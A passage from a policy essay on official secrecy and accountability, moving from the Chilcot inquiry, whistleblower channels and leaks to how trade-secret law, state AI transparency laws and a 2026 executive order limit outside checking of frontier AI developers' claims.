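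Brown promised the inquiry access to all government papers, and Chilcot told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the government had kept the promise (*Oral evidence*, 2015). His team obtained more than 150,000 documents, including cabinet minutes, legal advice, intelligence assessments and 30 notes from Blair to Bush. It also heard more than 150 witnesses. Few investigators of a secret decision have seen so much, though the inquiry had no access to American archives.

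Publishing the papers was much harder. The Cabinet Office's *Iraq Inquiry information sharing protocol* required the inquiry to get the government's agreement before publishing sensitive material. The cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, decided any appeal. Gus O'Donnell, who held the post until the end of 2011, refused to release Blair's notes to Bush because of a strong convention that leaders' exchanges stay private. According to the Gulf Times' *Blair Bush notes will remain secret*, Chilcot had pointed out that both leaders and two of Blair's aides had already described some of the talks in their memoirs. With the notes withheld, the public could not check those accounts against them.

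O'Donnell's successor, Jeremy Heywood, went through the material with Chilcot point by point from August 2013 to September 2014. They agreed to publish 29 of the notes with small deletions. Bush's side of the conversations stayed secret, as the Iraq Inquiry's *How to read and navigate the Report* explains.

This dispute held up the whole report. British inquiries let people they intend to criticize respond before publication, a step known as Maxwellisation. Chilcot would not send out draft criticisms until he knew what evidence he could print to support them, so Maxwellisation, which he had hoped to begin in October 2013, started a year later. Heywood later told MPs that the inquiry could carry on working in the meantime, and blamed its length on its scope, which covered nine years of policy and war. The scope probably explains most of how long the inquiry took, but Chilcot's account of the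 one-year delay to Maxwellisation is specific and fits the dates.

Brown had expected the inquiry to take a year. It took seven and cost £13,126,900, according to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons still to be learned from the Chilcot Inquiry* (2017). It was the longest of the ten inquiries examined in the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government funded inquiries*, at 84 months; the shortest took 16. An earlier committee of MPs had suggested reporting first on the decision to go to war and later on the aftermath. Chilcot thought the two were too closely connected to separate, and that doing so would have meant going through Maxwellisation twice. But a first report by 2011 or 2012, even an untidy one, would have been more useful to voters than a complete one in 2016.

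### "A certainty that was not justified"

In the Iraq Inquiry's statement on July 6, 2016, the day its report came out, Chilcot said that judgments about the threat from Iraq's weapons "were presented with a certainty that was not justified". The clearest example was Blair's foreword to the September 2002 dossier, in which he wrote that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees Britain's main intelligence assessments, had judged only that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological *agents*, and had not described even that as beyond doubt.

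The inquiry did not question that Blair believed what he wrote. It also criticized the Joint Intelligence Committee, which Blair's office had shown the foreword, for not making clear that the foreword went further than the intelligence did. The inquiry found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, or that other members of the committee had known about the written objections of Brian Jones, the defense intelligence specialist, and his chemical weapons expert. Their memos changed nothing in 2002, but investigators could later use them to prove that experts had objected before publication.

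### Who paid for the mistakes

Blair had been out of office for nine years when the Chilcot report appeared. He accepted responsibility for the decision "in full – without exception or excuse" in the Tony Blair Institute's *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016). He also insisted there had been no lies. Chilcot told MPs that he absolved Blair of "a personal and demonstrable decision to deceive", but that Blair had argued a case when he should have presented the issues and information fairly to Parliament.

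In November 2016 the Scottish National Party asked the Commons for an investigation into whether Tony Blair had misled it over Iraq. Alex Salmond argued that comparing Blair's statements with the facts would help restrain future prime ministers, according to BBC News' *MPs reject Tony Blair Iraq investigation*. Opponents answered that Chilcot had found no deliberate deceit and that Parliament should not make one man a scapegoat for a collective failure. MPs rejected the motion by 439 votes to 70. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee also declined to investigate, saying it would need new procedures to judge the facts fairly. It thought, however, that Parliament should be ready to act if new evidence emerged.

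John Scarlett, the official who had produced the dossier, became head of MI6 in 2004. Blair received a knighthood at the end of 2021. A later prime minister, David Cameron, bore some of the political consequences. He lost a Commons vote on possible military action in Syria in August 2013, when MPs were still wary after Iraq.

American officials fared much the same. George Tenet announced his resignation in June 2004, about a month before the first Senate report on Iraq, citing personal reasons. That December Bush awarded him the Presidential Medal of Freedom. Condoleezza Rice became secretary of state. The Washington Post reported in 2005 that two Army analysts who had wrongly judged the aluminum tubes unsuitable for rockets had received performance awards three years in a row. Lewis Libby, Dick Cheney's chief of staff, was a rare exception. In 2007 a jury convicted him of lying to investigators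 about the exposure of a CIA officer whose husband had criticized the case for war. His conviction did not concern the prewar intelligence itself, and Bush commuted his prison sentence.

There is a decent argument for this leniency. The inquiries blamed the analysts' errors mostly on shared assumptions, and a government that punishes honest mistakes will get analysts who avoid firm judgments. But that argument does not excuse officials who publicly claimed more than the analysts had told them, and neither country's legislature imposed any penalty for that. The Senate's comparison of speeches with intelligence came out in June 2008, after Bush had won re-election and with seven months left in office.

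The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee wanted a safeguard that would work earlier. A cabinet secretary who thinks a prime minister is ignoring the proper procedure for a decision can only protest or resign. The committee proposed that a prime minister who insisted on going ahead should have to put that on record in a formal written direction. In December 2017 it complained that the government had not accepted the case for stronger safeguards.

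### How an intelligence employee reports an "urgent concern"

An American analyst who objects to something secret can use a procedure that Congress created in 1998:

1. The employee or contractor takes the complaint to an inspector general. The U.S. Code (2021) lets people at different agencies choose among several of them.
2. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, a deadline that also appears in ODNI's *About this site*, from the office of the director of national intelligence.
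3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly. The employee must first give notice through the inspector general and follow the agency head's instructions on protecting secrets.

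In 2019 the procedure failed at the third step. On August 12 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on August 26. Maguire did not forward it within seven days. The Justice Department advised him that a president's phone call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, so the complaint was not legally an urgent concern. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, and after a public dispute they received it on September 25, 44 days after the officer filed it. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him.

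Congress has since removed that obstacle. A law for fiscal year 2022 gave inspectors general the sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. Later rules also forbid retaliation, which the 1998 law did not. ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures* says that employees who have exhausted their own agency's review can ask for an external one. The president can still dismiss the inspector general, as Trump dismissed Atkinson in 2020.

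The definition of an urgent concern does not cover false public justifications. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Disclosure of Urgent Concern Form* (2019) covers a serious abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. The law also covers false statements to Congress about such an activity, and reprisals against people who report concerns. It excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

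Suppose an Energy Department centrifuge expert had watched Rice tell CNN in September 2002 that Iraq's tubes were only really suited to nuclear programs. Rice was speaking to television viewers, not Congress. Even if she had said it to a Senate committee, her statement would have been about Iraq's purchases, not the running of an American intelligence program. A bold inspector general might have treated the suppression of the department's view as a serious deficiency, but the White House could have called it a difference of opinion. Congress could close this gap by also allowing complaints about public statements in which senior officials materially misstate what the agencies have concluded. The complaint could stay secret, and the committees could check it by comparing the public statement with the agencies' written conclusions.

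### Resigning over the Iran war

On March 17, 2026, less than three weeks into the war with Iran, Joe Kent resigned as director of the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together the government's intelligence on terrorism. He said he "cannot in good conscience" support the war (Kim, *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat*, 2026). He also claimed that Israel had used a pressure campaign to "deceive" Trump (Michigan Public, *Joe Kent, a top counterterrorism official, resigns citing Iran war*, 2026).

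The next day a senator asked the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, whether the intelligence supported Kent's view that there had been no imminent threat. Ratcliffe replied, "The intelligence reflects the contrary" (Tucker, Klepper and Groves, 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard won’t say whether she warned Trump*).

Kent gave up a powerful job to say this, which is some evidence that he meant it. His post also gave him access to much secret intelligence. But his record is a reason for caution. The New York Times reported that in 2025, as Tulsi Gabbard's acting chief of staff, he pressed analysts to rewrite an assessment on Venezuela so that nobody could use it against her or the president. His claim about Israel also concerns what persuaded Trump, and intelligence about Iran could not establish that.

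Gabbard's written statement that Iran had not tried to restore enrichment supports Kent on the nuclear threat. Ratcliffe may have been thinking of missiles or planned attacks. Neither Kent nor Ratcliffe published a document, so voters could only choose which of them to trust. The intelligence committees, however, can question both men in private and read the assessments from February. A resignation is most useful as a signal that there is something to investigate.

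Resignation can also leave a record. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior lawyer at the British Foreign Office, resigned in March 2003 because she thought invading Iraq would be unlawful. The government released her letter two years later with a passage removed. Journalists obtained the passage, which indicated that the attorney general had shared her view before he changed his mind.

### The Pentagon Papers and Snowden

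Leakers can show the public the documents themselves. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the Vietnam history known as the Pentagon Papers, began copying its 7,000 pages in 1969. He first tried to get senators to release it. The New York Times began publishing it on June 13, 1971, and on June 30 the Supreme Court refused to stop publication. *Outlawing Leaks* argues that recent developments have undermined the resulting balance, in which the government could try to prevent leaks but could not stop the press from publishing them.

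Sagar's conditions for a justified leak give a way to compare Ellsberg with Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor behind the 2013 leaks.

| Sagar's condition | Ellsberg | Snowden |
|---|---|---|
| It reveals an abuse of public authority | Largely met: presidents had misled the public about the war | Met for the phone records, which an appeals court ruled unlawful in 2015; doubtful for much ordinary foreign spying |
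| The evidence is clear and convincing | Met: the Pentagon's own history | Met: the NSA's own files and a court order |
| The danger to public safety is not disproportionate | Probably met: the government's own lawyer later said he had seen no trace of harm | Disputed: officials say that targets changed how they communicated |
| The disclosure is as limited as possible | Largely met: he held back the volumes on peace negotiations | Not met: he took a vast number of files and left journalists to choose |
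| The leaker comes forward | Yes, after 15 days | Yes, after four days, from abroad |

Both leaks corrected false public accounts, but the officials who had given those accounts suffered little as a result. Lyndon Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had left office before the Pentagon Papers appeared. The papers were not about Richard Nixon's presidency, but he suffered more because his aides sent a team to burgle the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. The judge dismissed the charges against Ellsberg over this and other misconduct, and the burglary became part of the Watergate scandal that forced Nixon to resign.

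In March 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told Senator Ron Wyden in public that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. Within three months, Snowden's documents showed that this was untrue. Clapper apologized for a "clearly erroneous" answer, stayed in office until January 2017 and never faced charges. Prosecutors did charge Snowden, who has lived in Russia since 2013. Someone considering a leak today can see that exposing the false answer brought far worse consequences than giving it. American courts also don't let leakers argue in their defense that the public needed to know, and the classification order gives no weight to the public's interest in knowing, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* points out.

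Yet the government prosecutes very few leakers. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, argues that this is largely deliberate. Senior officials leak to float ideas, fight rivals and send messages to other governments. They need some unauthorized leaks to go unpunished, because otherwise everyone would assume the White House had planted any secret that appeared in the newspapers. Leaks also help compensate for overclassification. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leaks* quotes Pozen's conclusion that key officials "share overlapping interests in maintaining a permissive culture".

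Sagar (2013) replied that the executive would stop many more leaks if it were not held back by the law, the difficulty of tracing leakers, and strong public feelings about press freedom. Prosecutions later became more common as phone and computer records made leakers easier to find, which fits Sagar's view. But rank still matters, as Pozen would expect. David Petraeus, a former CIA director who gave notebooks of classified information to his biographer, received probation and a fine in 2015. Reality Winner, a young contractor who sent one classified report to journalists, received more than five years in prison in 2018. If Pozen is even partly right, tolerated leaking is a poor check on public justifications, because the people with the most freedom to leak are often the ones giving those justifications.

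### Do democracies with stronger oversight do better?

*A Boom with Review* (Colaresi 2012) argues that oversight strengthens a country against its enemies, contrary to what officials often say. A public that expects to learn the truth later can more safely trust its leaders with secrets now, and leaders who expect exposure have less reason to abuse that trust. These leaders should then find it easier to get support and money for sound policies.

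To test this, Colaresi built a dataset of the institutions that let democracies look back at secret decisions: freedom of information laws that reach national security, legislatures' powers to investigate, and press freedom. He then compared countries' records in international disputes with a Bradley-Terry model, a method also used to rank sports teams from their results. The model gives each country an ability score, *a*, and the chance that country 1 beats country 2 is:

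P(1 beats 2) = exp(*a*₁) / (exp(*a*₁) + exp(*a*₂))

Two countries with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a dispute. If stronger oversight added 0.5 (an invented figure) to one country's score, its chance would rise to about 62%. Colaresi found that democracies with these oversight institutions were more likely to win disputes and inflicted more casualties on their enemies than democracies without them.

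The result counts against the claim that oversight must weaken a country's security, but it can't show that oversight causes the success. Countries with good investigative institutions may also have more capable civil services or better allies, and a statistical model can adjust only for differences researchers measure. The institutions are also legal powers, and legislators might not use them. Helga Hernes, who once led Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, writes in a review of Colaresi's later book that politicians and citizens in all democracies widely neglect covert operations.

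The measures of success are a bigger difficulty here, because a country can win a dispute and kill many enemy soldiers in a war it justified with false claims. The United States and Britain had some of the world's strongest investigative institutions in 2003, and they defeated Iraq's army in weeks.

Colaresi's 2014 book, *Democracy Declassified*, also linked retrospective oversight to higher military spending and more public support for military action. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018) noted that nobody had yet tested whether democracies with more of this oversight keep more secrets at the time, an important link in the argument, and set out to do so with data on military mobilizations carried out in private. Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* accepts that the Senate's report on CIA detention might restrain later presidents, but argues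 that Congress needs to examine decisions when presidents make them.

### When disclosure comes too late

How much a delay in disclosure matters depends on the penalty officials fear. A disclosure can change a vote for war only if it comes before the vote, and even then it may fail. In early 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at Britain's signals intelligence agency, leaked an American request for help spying on UN delegations ahead of a vote on Iraq. A newspaper published the request nearly three weeks before the invasion, but the war went ahead.

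Voters can punish a leader only at the next election, at most four years away for an American president and five for a British government. A US president in a second term cannot run again, so voters can punish only the president's party. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for a federal crime such as lying to Congress, and that period ran out in March 2018 for Clapper's answer to Wyden. Parliament or Congress can dismiss people only while they hold office. After that, officials risk mainly their reputations, and Blair and Tenet both received honors after the war.

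A late disclosure can still compensate victims or change the rules for the next decision. The prospect of disclosure can also deter officials who care how they will be remembered, though it is hard to measure how many do. For the Iran war, the time to act on a disclosure is short. A committee that obtains the February 2026 assessments in 2027 could still question the officials involved, cut funds or refer a false statement to prosecutors. If it waits for an inquiry as slow as Chilcot's, it will get the findings in 2034, five years after Trump's term ends.

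## Trade secrets and state secrets: what an AI developer may withhold

A company cannot classify information, so an AI developer that refuses to explain a decision usually relies on trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to keep secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) points out that this protection can extend beyond a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to test procedures, research ideas, knowledge of what did not work, and even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability. An unannounced capability can be a deep secret in Pozen's sense, because outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about.

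### The two kinds of secrecy compared

| | State secret | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To prevent harm to national security | To protect a competitive advantage |
| Legal test | For classification, that release could reasonably be expected to damage national security; in a lawsuit, the *Reynolds* test of "reasonable danger" | The information is secret, the owner protects it, and it is valuable because competitors don't have it |
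| Who may claim it | Officials with classification authority; in a lawsuit, only the government | Any owner, without asking anyone |
| Who checks the claim | Mostly the executive branch itself, and sometimes a judge | Nobody, unless someone contests it |
| What a court does | Removes the evidence from the case once the judge accepts the claim, and may end the case | Weighs the need for the evidence against the harm, and usually orders the owner to produce it under a protective order |
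| How long it lasts | Normally up to 25 years, though some records stay secret for 50 or 75 | Until the information becomes generally known, which may be never |
| Penalty for disclosure | Prosecution and possibly prison | Usually a lawsuit for damages or a court order; prison for deliberate theft |

A protective order lists the people who may read the evidence and forbids them to use it for anything except the case. When the parties are competitors, a judge may let only outside lawyers and independent experts read the evidence. Like special advocates, these lawyers cannot tell their clients what they have read. But they are the clients' own lawyers and can still discuss the rest of the case with them.

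A company has a weaker claim to secrecy in a lawsuit than the government does, but a stronger one against a legislature that wants to publish its information. A president can declassify a government secret without owing anyone money, but a trade secret is property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes property for public use.

### Evidence in lawsuits about AI

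Protective orders do not always get the evidence to the people who need it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found that courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of 24 disputes over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA evidence.

In a 2015 California case, *Chubbs*, the court thought published articles and patents gave the defense enough information about how TrueAllele worked. In *State v. Pickett* in 2021, a New Jersey court ordered access to the program's code. The defense could point to FST, a similar program whose code another court had already made its owner reveal. An audit had found that FST left out some weakly informative data, which its documentation did not disclose and which later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The New Jersey court also noted that TrueAllele's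 own developer had written six of the seven studies cited as proof that it worked.

People who want to see inside a system must first show why they need to, but often they can show this only with evidence from inside the system. Cen and her colleagues call this underlying problem a "Catch-22". The defendant in *Pickett* avoided it because someone else had already looked inside a similar program.

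The TrueAllele figure probably overstates how well a frontier developer could protect its secrets if someone sued it directly. TrueAllele's owner was not on trial, and courts protect outsiders to a case more strongly than the parties. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI at first refused on commercial grounds to give information about its models, but later set up two computers on which the newspapers' lawyers could search its training data. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours on the searches, the programs and search results stored on one machine were erased, and each side blamed the other. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny individual facts, nearly 500 million of them by OpenAI's count. The two sides eventually agreed on searches for web addresses and six-word sequences, which will miss articles that someone had paraphrased or republished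 elsewhere.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another copyright case, Meta said it had withheld the mix of data used to train its Llama 2 model "for competitive reasons". The court limited what the authors suing Meta could examine, partly because the raw dataset was large. A court can limit access to a company's information because of cost or size, even when the company's claim of secrecy fails.

Cen and colleagues suggest that judges look for substitutes for full disclosure. An expert might test a model under supervision without receiving its weights, or read a controlled sample of its logs. American judges already allow similar substitutes for classified documents in criminal trials. In both settings, whoever prepares the substitute may not know which detail matters.

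All of this helps only people who have a legal claim, such as an author whose book a company copied. Someone who merely doubts a developer's stated reason for rushing out a model usually has no claim and must rely on what the law requires the developer to publish.

### *Monsanto*: a promise the government had to pay to break

The leading case on forced publication is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). To register a pesticide for sale, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its health, safety and environmental test data. Congress changed the rules on secrecy in 1972 and again in 1978, so the Court's ruling on each piece of data depended on when Monsanto had submitted it.

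| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No explicit promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | The EPA would not disclose trade secrets | Possibly |
| After September 30, 1978 | The EPA could disclose much of the data | No |

The Court asked whether disclosure would upset a "reasonable investment-backed expectation", meaning one that a company had sensibly relied on when spending money. Monsanto had such an expectation in the middle period because the government had promised confidentiality. After 1978 the company knew the data might become public and could decide whether registration was worth that risk.

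Ballotpedia's *Ruckelshaus, Administrator, United States Environmental Protection Agency v. Monsanto Co* records that the Court voted 7 to 1 to vacate a lower court's ruling in Monsanto's favor. The Court held only that disclosing the data from the middle period "may constitute a taking under certain conditions". It did not strike down part of the law, although Hattingh writes that it did. The difference matters to a legislature because, if disclosure is a taking, the government may still be able to disclose the data and compensate the owner.

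The U.S. Supreme Court majority added that an industry long under "great public concern and significant government regulation" could not reasonably count on secrecy unless the government promised it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected in a separate opinion that the industry was just as heavily regulated after 1972, when the majority thought Monsanto could expect secrecy. AI developers could use the majority's reasoning in their favor, because hardly any regulation applied to them until 2025. A government lawyer would answer that the public has been worried about AI for years.

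### *Philip Morris*: secrecy without a promise

A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients, in order of amount. The companies treated the lists as trade secrets. The state could publish a list whenever doing so "could reduce risks to public health", according to *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*, a 2002 decision by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts.

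The full court reversed an earlier panel's decision to uphold the law (Wolf and Barzilay, 2003, *Court Rejects State Law Compelling Ingredient Disclosure*). Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002) summarizes two of the reasons. The state had not tailored the law closely enough to its health aims, so the court had to weigh speculative benefits against the certain loss of valuable secrets. The state also offered the companies no substantial benefit in exchange. Monsanto had received a pesticide registration, but Massachusetts was only letting companies keep selling a legal product.

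This ruling protects companies more than *Monsanto* does. Massachusetts had never promised secrecy, but Hattingh explains that the court found the companies could reasonably expect it because of the long American tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their recipes secret. The court also blocked publication instead of leaving the companies to claim money afterwards. But the ruling is a weak precedent because, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2004) notes, the three judges split three ways, and two who agreed on the legal test disagreed about the result. Judges in California and New York also do not have to follow it.

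The two cases show why legislators should be careful about promising confidentiality now. Suppose a state promises AI developers in 2026 to keep their risk assessments confidential, then decides in 2029 to publish them. *Monsanto* suggests that the state might have to compensate developers for publishing the assessments it received in those three years. It could change the rule for later assessments much more cheaply, particularly if it gave developers something valuable in return, such as protection from some lawsuits. But if it waited until 2040, developers could argue, as the tobacco companies did, that secrecy had become the tradition.

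### The redaction rules in late 2026

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

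The table draws on the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), on the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the earlier version of the RAISE Act, and on the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer may remove from public documents | Whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey other laws | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safety or security measures |
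| Justification | It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without giving away the secret | The same | None required in the public summary |
| How long it keeps the full information | Five years | Five years | At least ten years after release for detailed records of the model, its tests and its safeguards |
| Who may see the full text | The law names nobody | The law names nobody, but the new state office can write further rules | The EU's AI Office receives the full report, except for what national security law requires the company to remove |

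The public may learn less from the European code than from either state law, since a signatory publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. But the regulator, the AI Office, learns far more. It gets the developer's detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would fail, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection makes it harder for the company to show only favorable examples. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the Commission's power to demand information and access to models began on August 2, 2026.

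American state officials mostly see summaries. Every three months or so, a large developer must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. If California's attorney general thought a redaction in a public document was unnecessary, the state could sue the developer for failing to publish a compliant document, and would probably get the full text under a protective order. But the attorney general would have to suspect that the redaction was unnecessary without having read the redacted text. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations.

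Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This ban could cover some selective disclosure. If a developer published a test its model had passed and redacted one it had failed, the remaining text might be accurate word for word and still mislead. An employee who works on these risks can report a suspected violation to California's attorney general, and the company may not use a confidentiality agreement to prevent the report.

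The two state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. De Mooy (2026) warns in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that more efficient algorithms and cheap later training can produce dangerous capabilities below this kind of threshold. Neither law would require a developer to publish anything about such a model, even with redactions.

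### Hattingh's two remedies

Hattingh criticized draft bills in September 2025, and the final laws fixed neither of the main problems. New York's also lost a safeguard when lawmakers rewrote it to match California's. An early version, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, let the attorney general read the unredacted safety plan on request and made the developer keep it for five years after the model was withdrawn. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, stresses the wide rulemaking power of the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Under the statute, the office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, so it could perhaps restore the lost access by regulation.

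The first remedy would bar a developer from redacting, as a trade secret, information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact that information for another reason, such as public safety. This wording would have a better chance in court than the Massachusetts tobacco law because it is narrower. The Massachusetts law allowed publication whenever doing so "could" reduce a risk.

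The second is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send the attorney general each redaction with its justification. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer could defend the redaction or propose another way to give the public the same information. It would then publish the corrected document. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and some states' rules on fracking already let officials challenge claims of trade secrecy.

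Hattingh considers the first remedy more important because it would set developers' expectations early. The second looks easier to achieve. Letting an official read a document in confidence does not publish it, so the document keeps most of its commercial value and the company has little basis for claiming a taking. The second remedy would also quickly show how often developers redact too much, which nobody outside the companies now knows.

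Developers have a serious case for confidentiality. If a company had to publish a cheap and effective safety test that competitors could copy once they knew the basic idea, it would have less reason to pay for the next one. A detailed account of a model's safeguards can help people get around them. Developers also use other companies' data and tools under agreements not to reveal them. Martinez, writing for a business law review, worries that California's permission to redact covers only published documents, so a report to the state might break one of those agreements. That risk seems manageable, since the developer writes the summary and can usually describe a danger without describing a supplier's product. The first two arguments are good reasons to keep a test or the details of a safeguard out of public documents, but not to withhold them from a regulator who can keep them confidential.

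### When the two secrecies overlap

Frontier AI developers increasingly handle both trade secrets and state secrets. Their models can find weaknesses in computer systems, which interests intelligence agencies, and the developers sell to the armed forces.

A developer in California or New York may redact information to protect national security even if no official has classified it or asked for the redaction. The EU code is stricter and allows such a redaction in the report to the AI Office only when a national security law requires it. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If a defense contract forbade a company to discuss how its model behaved in a military test, the company might lawfully leave that test out of its public report, and readers could not check what the contract said.

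The government can also use a company's trade secrecy to withhold information. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, as well as classified documents, from disclosure. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. An official who would rather not publish an embarrassing test result can therefore give either trade secrecy or classification as a lawful reason.

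### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government test powerful models for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to be covered. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing".

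Ten days later the government used a compulsory power. *Under the Radar* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that export controls barred it from giving foreigners, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. He had reportedly learned that users could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. The department let selected partners regain access on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable on June 30. De Mooy puts the shutdown at 19 days.

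The speed may have been justified, since a model that helps foreign spies break into computers is dangerous from the first day. But customers who lost the models had no published standard for judging the decision, and outsiders knew the wording of the order to Anthropic only from a reported leak. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. By August, about 100 organizations had early access to frontier models, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

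Semafor reported that the White House discussed its testing framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, to stop publishing its assessments of models. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

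A Semafor columnist defends some of this secrecy, arguing that there is less to hide than critics imagine because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. The columnist adds that the main benefit of early testing is a head start on new methods of attack and defense, which the government would want to keep private anyway. This justifies keeping the test questions and results secret, but it doesn't explain why the public may not know which kinds of capability lead to a review, how long a review can last or how a developer can appeal. De Mooy points out that the government has for decades published the technical thresholds at which encryption and computer hardware need an export license, while keeping its methods of assessing them classified. Thompson's second-order publicity depends on public rules of this kind, but the AI framework's rules are secret too.

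The government may also lack access to a developer's newest models. America First notes that developers use these models internally before announcing them, and estimates that in early 2026 they were about two months ahead of public ones. The order's testing applies to models a company plans to release. The framework also provides for talks about models still in development, but it is unclear whether officials may test those. A developer that cites an unreleased model's abilities to justify a decision could be describing something no official has examined.

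### Who can check when each side cites the other

Suppose a developer releases a model months early. The developer says that a foreign rival was about to release something similar and that classified government tests showed the model was safe. It cannot share the test results because they are classified. The government will not release them either, and says they contain the developer's trade secrets.

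| Who might check | The developer's secrets | The classified results | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists and the public | No | No | Both exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act |
| State officials | Summaries, or more if they sue | Normally no | They have no right to federal secrets |
| The EU's AI Office | Yes, if the developer signed the code | No, if US law forbids sharing them | The missing part may be the part that matters |
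| The testing agency's inspector general | What the agency holds, and company documents by subpoena | Yes | The president can dismiss the inspector |
| A federal judge | Yes, under a protective order | Perhaps, in private | Someone must have grounds to sue, and the government may claim the state secrets privilege |
| A congressional committee | Yes, by subpoena | Yes; members need no security clearance, though their staff do | The majority has to want to know |

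Only the last three can combine both halves. The judge in California who ruled on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic could test the government's reasons because Anthropic sued and the government handed over its file. In the example, the developer and the government agree, so neither has reason to sue, and an inspector general or a committee would have to start the inquiry.

Either could begin by finding out whose secrecy is preventing disclosure. A company can waive its own trade secrets, and the government can declassify its own results. The committee could ask the developer to agree in writing that the government may publish any of the developer's commercial information in the test results. If the developer agreed, officials would have to defend the classification without relying on trade secrecy. If the developer refused, it could no longer blame the government alone for its silence.

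The claim about the foreign rival is harder to check. The rival's progress is the rival's trade secret, and what American officials know about it may come from spying. The developer cannot waive either kind of secrecy, and it may have heard only a summary in a briefing. A cleared reviewer would have to read the underlying intelligence and compare it with what the developer told the public.

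## Applying these procedures to AI developers' confidential claims

When an AI developer defends a decision with inside knowledge, its claims are usually about what its model can do, how safe the model is, or what competitors have or will soon have. Capability claims are often the easiest to check, because the developer can demonstrate the capability in private. Safety claims take longer to check, because a model that behaved well in every test may still behave badly afterwards. Claims about competitors are the hardest, because the developer itself may be guessing.

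### The cryptography statement

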